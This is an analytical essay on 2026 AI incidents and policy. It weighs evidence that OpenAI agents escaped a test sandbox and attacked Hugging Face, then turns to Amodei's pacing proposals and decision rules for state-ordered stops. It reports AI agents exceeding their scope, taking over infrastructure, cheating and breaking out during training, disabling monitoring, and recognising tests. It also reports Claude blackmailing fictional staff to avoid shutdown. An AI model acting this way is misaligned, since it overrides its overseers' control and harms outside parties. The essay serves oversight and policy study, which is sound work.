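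On these figures, Astra, the newer model, was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack outside its scope. In OpenAI's honeypot test, however, Sol often attacked the forbidden target and Astra never did. The results may differ because the institute's test requires skill as well as willingness. Sol may have tried as often as Astra and failed more, so counting attempts would be more informative than counting completed attacks. Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation could also have raised its score. Neither test alone can establish whether Astra is better at staying in scope.

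### What near misses can and cannot establish

The attack on Hugging Face did real damage and came close to doing worse. One agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but no OpenAI safeguard would have stopped it.

One such event is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Before July, a developer could have argued that a sandbox would contain its agents, or that agents working on separate tasks would not organise themselves. The attack disproved both claims. This single case also showed which protections failed, including a correct alert that staff investigated and set aside.

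The rate of incidents depends on the number of runs. If OpenAI had 80 losses of control, the rate was 1 in 12,500 for a million runs, or 1 in 1.25 million for 100 million runs. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs since July but hasn't published a total, so outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's complaint counts 80, hundreds of times fewer, so the two counts probably use very different definitions. A company that searches its records more carefully will also find more incidents, even if its models are behaving better.

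Incidents may also share a cause. Most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined an attack that others had started, so they were not 700 independent failures. If one testing company's mistake led to breaches at several developers, those breaches are weaker evidence about the developers' models than the same number of unrelated breaches would be.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns. If OpenAI did report more than 80 incidents to investigators and 27 to the public, about two thirds were missing from the public record. The missing cases could be trivial or the most embarrassing. In a November post on agents that disable monitoring, Redwood Research complained that OpenAI was not transparent about which cases reach human review.

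The size of the worst case is even harder to infer. If none of the 80 incidents killed anyone, and they were independent and typical of future ones, up to about 1 in 27 such incidents could still be deadly, by the rule of three. In reality, future incidents will involve more capable models and different targets. These agents were trying to get information about a test, and keeping Hugging Face running was useful for that. We can't infer from their behaviour what agents would do if their task gave them a reason to destroy something.

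Near misses can also make the danger look greater than it was. If an agent had tried to delete Hugging Face's machines, the company might have noticed sooner, or it might have restored everything from backups. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so calling an event a near miss always involves some judgement.

### Security failure or early loss of control?

Some commentators see the events of 2026 mainly as failures of ordinary security. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would prefer accounts of it to read like crash reports. A manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure. People had left passwords exposed on the internet, which is common, and OpenAI had given its agents a shared service that the agents could take over.

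OpenAI's experiments give this reading some support. The company calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, messages between agents and very persistent models. When it gave agents the same exercises with the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases more than 100-fold. However, OpenAI made this comparison itself and describes some of the experiments as preliminary.

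Others see an early form of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and cannot readily be stopped. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways nobody intended. Neither view depends on malice, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was none on OpenAI's part.

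The strongest evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's report on training runs that rewarded agents for cheating and for breaking out of their assigned environment. Cheating, probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased as training went on. In July, the company fixed one flaw and the agents found another within about a day. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) therefore say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

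Both readings are partly right. Better security would probably have prevented this attack, but OpenAI's training had made its agents more likely to look for weaknesses in that security. The agents clearly acted outside OpenAI's authority, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could readily have stopped them. It could end the exercises, and did so soon after it understood what was happening, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

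An experiment could help decide which problem matters more. Outside researchers would leave a route out of a sealed replica of a test environment and give agents solvable tasks, with the instructions and safeguards of a commercial product. If the agents almost never took the route, impossible tasks and missing safeguards would explain most of what happened in July. If they often took it, or if each new model took it more often under the same conditions, the models would be the main problem. The researchers would also need to vary how much harm leaving would cause and check whether the agents had recognised the test.

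Wijk and colleagues could not answer whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. If the logs also recorded the total number of runs, outsiders could calculate how often agents escape and whether that rate rises or falls with each generation of models.

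## Is the evidence enough to move either side?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the kind of evidence that would justify stronger action on AI. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and at the end of November he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. He has information that outsiders don't, and also a company to protect.

### What changed Amodei's mind

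In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thought that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, but only if there was "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and the danger was specific enough for lawmakers to write a rule that might address it. Until then, he favoured laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, partly because disclosure would help reveal how serious the risks were. He added that an honest search must also be able to find evidence of a lack of danger.

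Most of Amodei's evidence at that point came from laboratory tests. When researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then became destructive in other ways, apparently because it had started treating itself as a "bad person". Critics called such experiments artificial. Amodei replied that ordinary training might accidentally create the same conditions, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. He still rejected the argument from first principles that misaligned AI was inevitable, or even probable.

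In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down AI: it had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and there had been the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei conceded that the attack had injured nobody and done little economic damage, but argued that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

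The attack meets his January standard better than the acceleration does. It was concrete and happened outside the laboratory, so the complaint about artificial tests doesn't apply. The acceleration should have moved him less, because he had written in January that the feedback loop had already started and would speed up rapidly in the coming months. It should still shift the view of someone who had doubted that prediction.

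The botnet is an extrapolation that assumes alignment stays as bad as it was in July while capability grows. Tests of GPT-6 Astra give mixed evidence for that assumption. The model left OpenAI's honeypot alone, but it completed more out-of-scope attacks than its predecessor in the British government's tests. Testers could at least check the worry between March and September 2027, by testing whether the best models can seize machines on a simulated network and hold them against active defenders.

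Amodei's change of position was also smaller than it looks. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because rivals and authoritarian states would carry on. But he allowed for a slight moderation, in which democracies would hold autocracies back with chip export controls and use the lead to build more carefully. His September plan depends on the same lead, which he wants to keep as large as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He had also come to think that extra time had become more useful. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, whereas current ones offer many lessons. So he could have moved towards slowing down without changing his estimate of the danger.

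More evidence arrived in November, after Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's own help was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Earlier evidence on automated research showed AI doing more of the work, but not that progress had sped up. The estimate partly fills that gap, and it comes from outside the company. But AI helps most with well-specified tasks, and separating its contribution from that of extra computing power takes judgement.

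### What would make Anthropic stop?

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

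Amodei did not name a test result or an incident that would change his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and finds no explanation of why Amodei holds the belief or why he expects to notice if it is wrong. Anthropic's nearer-term commitment has the same weakness. The company moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Outsiders have no published measure for judging whether it should be satisfied.

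Anthropic could make a firmer commitment, such as promising to stop if its inspectors found a smaller share of planted faults in each of two successive generations of models. Amodei has reason to be wary of fixed lines like this. He wrote in a January footnote that some lines in Anthropic's own voluntary rules had seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly. That is a reason to revise a bad measure openly, but it doesn't justify going without one.

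Critics also doubt Amodei's motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Anthropic had completed the largest stock market flotation on record less than two weeks before the November essay, and WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors apparently didn't think the delay would cost the company much. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

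His call for a slowdown is weak evidence of danger if he would have made it on either track because it suited Anthropic. That doesn't weaken the evidence from the July attack, which OpenAI admitted and outsiders investigated.

### Why the AI Futures Project wants a pause now

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed much of the essay and supported the first three principles, but wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

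He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because he doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that is far more capable than people. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so if only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably catch up before the safety work was finished.

A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two could then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would therefore be conditional on how China responds.

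He also used his group's forecasting model to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before a new model helps build the next, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

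These are medians from very wide ranges, and the first row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The same model estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a slightly higher figure would be far less than six weeks. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to how much time it gains.

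Amodei's figures support part of the objection. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is too short to provide the extra time unless export controls lengthen it or China slows down too. Zvi's partial answer is that the effective lead is larger, because a Chinese company that caught up might not push the frontier much further by itself.

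China's first reaction to the September essay was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The essay's proposal came with tighter export controls, so we can't infer from this reaction how China would respond to an American pause. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises on AI risk, doubts that a treaty could get through the US Senate. He tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he expects the two presidents to deal directly with each other, but only after an AI incident that kills people. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

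Lifland and Amodei mostly agree about what happened in 2026 but disagree about how hard alignment is. No incident shows how many years a solution will take. OpenAI's admission that it can't yet fully rely on alignment fits both views.

### The case against alarm

Sarma and colleagues found no effect of AI in national economic statistics in early 2026, as one would expect if AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, took decades to raise output much because factories had to be rebuilt around it. A similar delay would give workers and governments time to adapt.

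This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need millions of businesses to adopt them first. Amodei also expects many of AI's effects on society to come a few years after the capabilities. If people on both sides expect slow economic change, seeing it shouldn't change either side's view.

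Other sceptics doubt the technology. In September 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, progress could level off before the most extreme dangers arise. But the July attack did not require human-level intelligence. Amodei believes LeCun also thinks that AI systems won't do dangerous things unprompted, because companies train them to do what people ask. The attack is direct evidence against that view.

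Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. METR's trouble with its longest tasks supports his point about measurement. Poor measurement should lower confidence in any claim about the speed of progress, including the claim that it is manageable.

The January essay gave opponents of regulation remarks they could cite. A Lawfare article pointed to Amodei's comments about uncertainty and honest evidence-seeking, and urged legislators to match his humility. That advice still applies to the details of a law, even though Amodei has since called for much more legislation.

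President Trump rejected the September proposal outright. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In answer, the article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. His argument is a fair warning about who might write the rules, but it doesn't bear on whether the models are dangerous. Neither does Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", because winning could be extremely valuable even if the race is extremely dangerous.

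His administration has acted as if there is some danger. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. As Amodei notes, it has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and its accord with AI companies advocated steps similar to his proposed embedded evaluators.

### What experts and the public think

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

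In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute also concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 date for AGI is therefore probably too late, but an expert who is wrong about when AGI will arrive can still be right about whether people will control it. The panel also answered before the July attack, so its forecasts can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

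People inside the companies are more worried, or at least more willing to say so. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees, from every US frontier company, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, but they chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of their colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, which made signing less risky. A person can also support building such tools without believing it is time to use them.

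Trent reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger's view deserves attention, but people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to choose alignment work.

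Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, who doesn't name the survey. The result could depend heavily on how the question was worded, and it could combine different complaints. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents during the summer. Someone who dislikes a data centre near their home might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having a view on loss of control. Politicians can use polls like this to judge what voters may support, but the polls add almost nothing to the evidence about danger from incidents and tests.

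### How far should each side move?

The table gives three plausible sets of likelihood ratios for the evidence from 2026. Ratios above 1 favour the dangerous track, and those below 1 favour the safe one. The last two rows apply the combined ratio to beliefs at the start of 2026 that the dangerous track was 10% or 80% likely.

| Evidence from 2026 | Doubtful reading | Middle reading | Alarmed reading |
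|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped and attacked outsiders, and staff missed several warnings | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Astra recognises tests more often, and its written reasoning reveals less | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as a year earlier | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Astra ignored the honeypot, and OpenAI noticed September's escape within 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Companies delayed models and admitted outside evaluators | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
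| **Combined ratio** | **0.9** | **3** | **20** |
| Starting from 10% | 9% | 25% | 69% |
| Starting from 80% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

These ratios are judgements, and the combined 20 is probably too high because the rows aren't independent. Faster progress could have contributed to both the escapes and the weaker checks, in which case combining their ratios counts it more than once in favour of the alarmed reading. The laboratory trial of novices was too weak to change the totals much.

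The middle reading seems the most reasonable. Several separate protections failed in July, including human review of a correct alert, and that is considerably more likely if control is falling behind. The ratio isn't much higher because a developer on the safe track could still have failures like these one summer and learn from them.

Someone who began with a low prior for the dangerous track should therefore be more concerned than a year ago, but should still think the safe track is more likely. Someone who began with a high prior has no good reason to lower it. The encouraging results are real, but the discouraging ones outweigh them, and two of the strongest encouraging results come from OpenAI's account of its own systems.

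How far people should change their views also depends on what they expected. Zvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had grown far more alarmed as details of the July attack emerged, "as they should given what they previously believed". People who had trusted the companies to supervise their agents well had much more to revise than those who had already assumed the supervision was poor.

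The attack may also change why someone is worried without changing how much. The July agents acted mainly to do well on a test. That is closer to the messy, unpredictable misbehaviour that Amodei described in January than to the single-minded pursuit of power for its own sake that a pessimist might have expected.

Much of the disagreement cannot be settled by this evidence. Suppose that an existential catastrophe can happen only on the dangerous track. A sceptic who puts the chance of that track at 10% and the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% must think that the track ends in catastrophe 1% of the time. If the evidence raised the sceptic's estimate for the dangerous track to 25%, their estimate for catastrophe would rise to only 0.25%. A concerned person who starts at 80% and 25% must think that the track ends in catastrophe about 31% of the time, and the same evidence would raise their estimate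 for catastrophe from 25% to about 29%. The events of 2026 are good evidence about whether control is keeping up, but they provide very little evidence about whether the right figure is 1% or 31%.

Whether to pause now therefore depends mainly on a person's prior beliefs, especially about how hard alignment is. Support for milder measures depends much less on those beliefs. Amodei and Lifland both want embedded evaluators and mandatory testing. Fist and Khan, who stress how uncertain the risks are, favour preparing now to slow automated AI research if necessary, through policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

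Anthropic's delay could provide a little evidence about how hard alignment is. If a few extra months of safety work helped the company's inspectors find many more planted faults, even in more capable models, and outside examiners confirmed this, Lifland would have some reason to expect alignment work to take less time. If several such delays brought no improvement, Amodei's extra year or two would look much too short.

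## How much evidence should the state need before it forces a stop?

A government can reasonably act against a danger it thinks is unlikely. Cities make landlords install fire escapes even though most buildings will never burn, because a fire escape is cheap and a fire can kill everyone inside. Demolishing the building would also prevent the fire, but people would not accept demolition on the same evidence. How much evidence a state needs before it stops an AI developer likewise depends on what would be lost by stopping and how much danger it would remove.

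### A simple decision rule

One way to weigh these things is to compare the expected loss that an intervention avoids with its cost:

intervene if p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, and e is the share of that risk that the intervention removes. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. C is the cost of the intervention, including the benefits people would have had from the AI.

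Suppose that stopping development would cost $500 billion and remove a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion, which is less than half of the world's annual output. The government should then intervene if

p > C ÷ (e × L) = $500 billion ÷ (0.2 × $50 trillion) = 5%.

An official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% should order the stop and one who puts it at 4% should not, although both think it very unlikely.

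The table shows how the threshold for p changes with the other numbers, keeping the loss at $50 trillion.

| Share of risk removed (e) | Cost of $100 billion | Cost of $500 billion | Cost of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 20% | 100% | never justified |

The threshold doubles if e halves or C doubles. A small measure is not always easier to justify than a big one. Withdrawing one model for three weeks might cost only $2 billion, but if it removed 0.1% of the risk, the threshold would be 4%, almost as high as for the $500 billion stop.

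It is easy to overestimate e. In Lifland's forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. An order that binds only one country could even increase the risk. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Stopping alone would raise the risk from 50% to 60%, so e would be −0.2. If the rival stopped as well, the risk would fall to 10% and e would be 0.8.

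The 5% threshold is different from a standard of proof. A court could demand strong evidence that the risk is at least 5%, and a government could provide it even if everyone agreed that the catastrophe would probably not happen. But a law that required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would raise the threshold to 50%, ten times the level in this example.

### Where the rule breaks down

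$50 trillion is far too low an estimate of the loss from human extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the loss is $80,000 trillion and the threshold for the $500 billion stop falls to about 0.003%. Someone who put the risk of extinction at only 0.25% would have to support the stop. Even a weak argument for danger can then justify a very costly order, so the rule is no longer much help in separating good evidence from bad.

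Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that, in theory, a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. But they argue that AI's benefits may be unlimited too, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Carlsmith more usefully compares the risk that a delay removes each year with the risk that it adds. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points if humanity's survival matters most, or about 1 percentage point if the lives of people alive today matter most. He thinks the first few years of a well-run slowdown would easily achieve this.

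The comparison also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If the total risk from AI is 1%, and each year of delay has to remove at least 0.1 percentage points, the delay can't last more than ten years. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. His calculation assumes a slowdown that binds everyone and ends when it should, which no government could promise.

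Another problem is that nobody knows p. Casper and colleagues quote a book by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AGI because we have no past data to check the estimates against. But a government only needs to know whether p is above the threshold. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, people will still disagree about a measure with a threshold of 5%, but everyone should support one with a threshold of 0.01%. So not knowing p is a much better objection to an expensive stop, which has a high threshold, than to a cheap inspection, which has a low one.

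The rule also leaves out the risk that a government would abuse the power to stop a company. Suppose there is a 1% chance of abuse that would cost $20 trillion in lost freedom and prosperity. That adds $200 billion to the expected cost of the intervention and raises the threshold from 5% to 7%. Any dollar figure for lost freedom is crude, but leaving it out treats the loss as zero.

Governments could realistically abuse a safety power, for example by using it to punish a company. Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but one of his main concerns is that international restraint would concentrate power. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties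 online, joined a court brief opposing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will change society much as electricity and the internet did. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises this view and grants that the economy fits it so far, since growth is average and unemployment is below 5%. He then asks what would follow if it is wrong. Unlike cars, which changed the world but did not improve themselves, an AI system that could improve itself might develop capabilities that strain the economy, the law and governments.

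Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Thompson considers AI abnormal because some of its dangers emerge without even its developers knowing of them, and that he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He doesn't specify the rules, so they define extraordinary interventions themselves, by three features:

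- **Anticipated harm:** the government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, without clear evidence that the harm will occur.
- **Burdens on others:** the restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- **Bypassing normal process:** officials rely on unilateral powers, such as emergency declarations, and avoid the procedures that make them accountable.

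The more of these three features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. It needs still more if a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk. By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. Licences for new models would be far more extraordinary, as would restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

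They also expect mild controls to grow into severe ones. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months, so a government trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance how far they would go, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where researchers may travel. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who wants a power to stop AI development.

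Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can misjudge a new technology, but not how often they do. They also mention a contrasting case, in which Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

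Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could use them for free, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. In biology, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker has used AI.

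Resilience raises the threshold for a forced stop. If better defences halved the loss from a catastrophe (L), the 5% threshold would become 10%. But an official deciding today has to use today's value of L, which reflects only the defences that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little to build better ones, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

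Their argument is stronger against rules meant to prevent misuse than against rules for a developer that has lost control of its own system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. An order to stop that research model would have burdened the company responsible, and it would have come after some harm had happened. It would therefore have lacked one of the three features and most of another. An order that also stopped every other developer would have needed much more justification.

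The attack also supports Thompson's point that dangers can emerge unexpectedly. But unknown dangers are mainly a reason to raise p. They don't help a government identify which restriction would work, and they may make e harder to estimate.

### Can a high bar keep the evidence from arriving?

A government that waits for strong evidence depends on somebody to look for it and report it. Casper and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to avoid doing both. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. If regulators act only on documented danger, not documenting it also helps a company avoid regulatory action.

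A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and the earlier successes helped engineers discount warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to start process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

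Their 15 suggested measures include government registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and records of how a developer would shut a system down. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared, including the United States, China and the EU, fully required independent risk assessments.

A forced stop is substantive regulation, so this argument doesn't lower the bar for one. It supports compulsory inspection long before the evidence meets that bar. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%, below the 5% threshold. Inspections have a 10% chance of revealing that the risk is really 21%, and a 90% chance of revealing that it is 1%. The government would do nothing without inspections, but would order a stop if they revealed the 21% risk. It would then spend $500 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2.1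 trillion, for a net gain of $1.6 trillion. A 10% chance of that gain makes the inspections worth $160 billion, surely far more than they would cost.

The figures are invented, and the inspections are worth that much only if they find the danger in time and the government acts on it. But the example shows that an inspection is valuable because the government is still unsure, so it is a mistake to require as much evidence for an inspection as for a stop.

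Companies might object that 15 new duties are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Another objection is that inspections could lead to tighter control later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, as evidence should. Their answer is too optimistic, since a frightened government can misread a finding or use it as a pretext. Requiring a separate legal decision, with its own standard of evidence, before any stop would reduce this danger.

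Like people who favour stronger government powers, Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety research. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, and disagree mostly about what the government may do afterwards.

Winter and Bullock base their strategy on this area of agreement. They would avoid restricting AI for now and spend heavily on the government's ability to regulate it competently later. This means hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and setting up secure ways to share information, all of which can take years. Much of this would require little of companies. They write that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

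They also want rules that officials can update. In 2024, a California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, lawmakers would have had to pass another one to cover models like DeepSeek's.

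Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would pay for itself many times over. This argument goes too far because, like the decision rule with a near-infinite loss, it would justify almost any spending that might help, and the cheaper measures can be justified without it.

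A more serious difficulty is that deferring restriction works only if clear evidence arrives early enough for the government to respond. If AI research sped up tenfold, the time left to respond could be shorter than the time a legislature needs to pass a law. Winter and Bullock partly anticipate this by suggesting rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". A legislature could now enact a power to stop a developer, specify the evidence required and the right to appeal, and leave the power unused until that evidence appears.

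### What states can already do

Some governments can already stop a model before anyone has died. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than a week after Fable 5's general release. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline to Comply* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, calls the export controls the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced models. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

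Officials based the order on national security. Export controls can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. National Law Review notes that a company could break such a rule without any foreign employee logging in to the model, because its internal software might automatically send those employees' requests to it. This helps explain how an order about foreigners ended everyone's access to the product.

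Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and it objected that other public models could find the same flaws. This objection is mainly about e in the decision rule. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 would have removed almost none of the risk, and even a high p would not have justified the order. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, but outsiders can't check reasons it hasn't published.

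Secrecy remained a problem after the order ended. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models in the United States, whose framework the administration had not released by mid-October. It was unclear even which models the system covered. Companies could not easily prepare for the system without seeing its standards.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The article doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would justify such a request.

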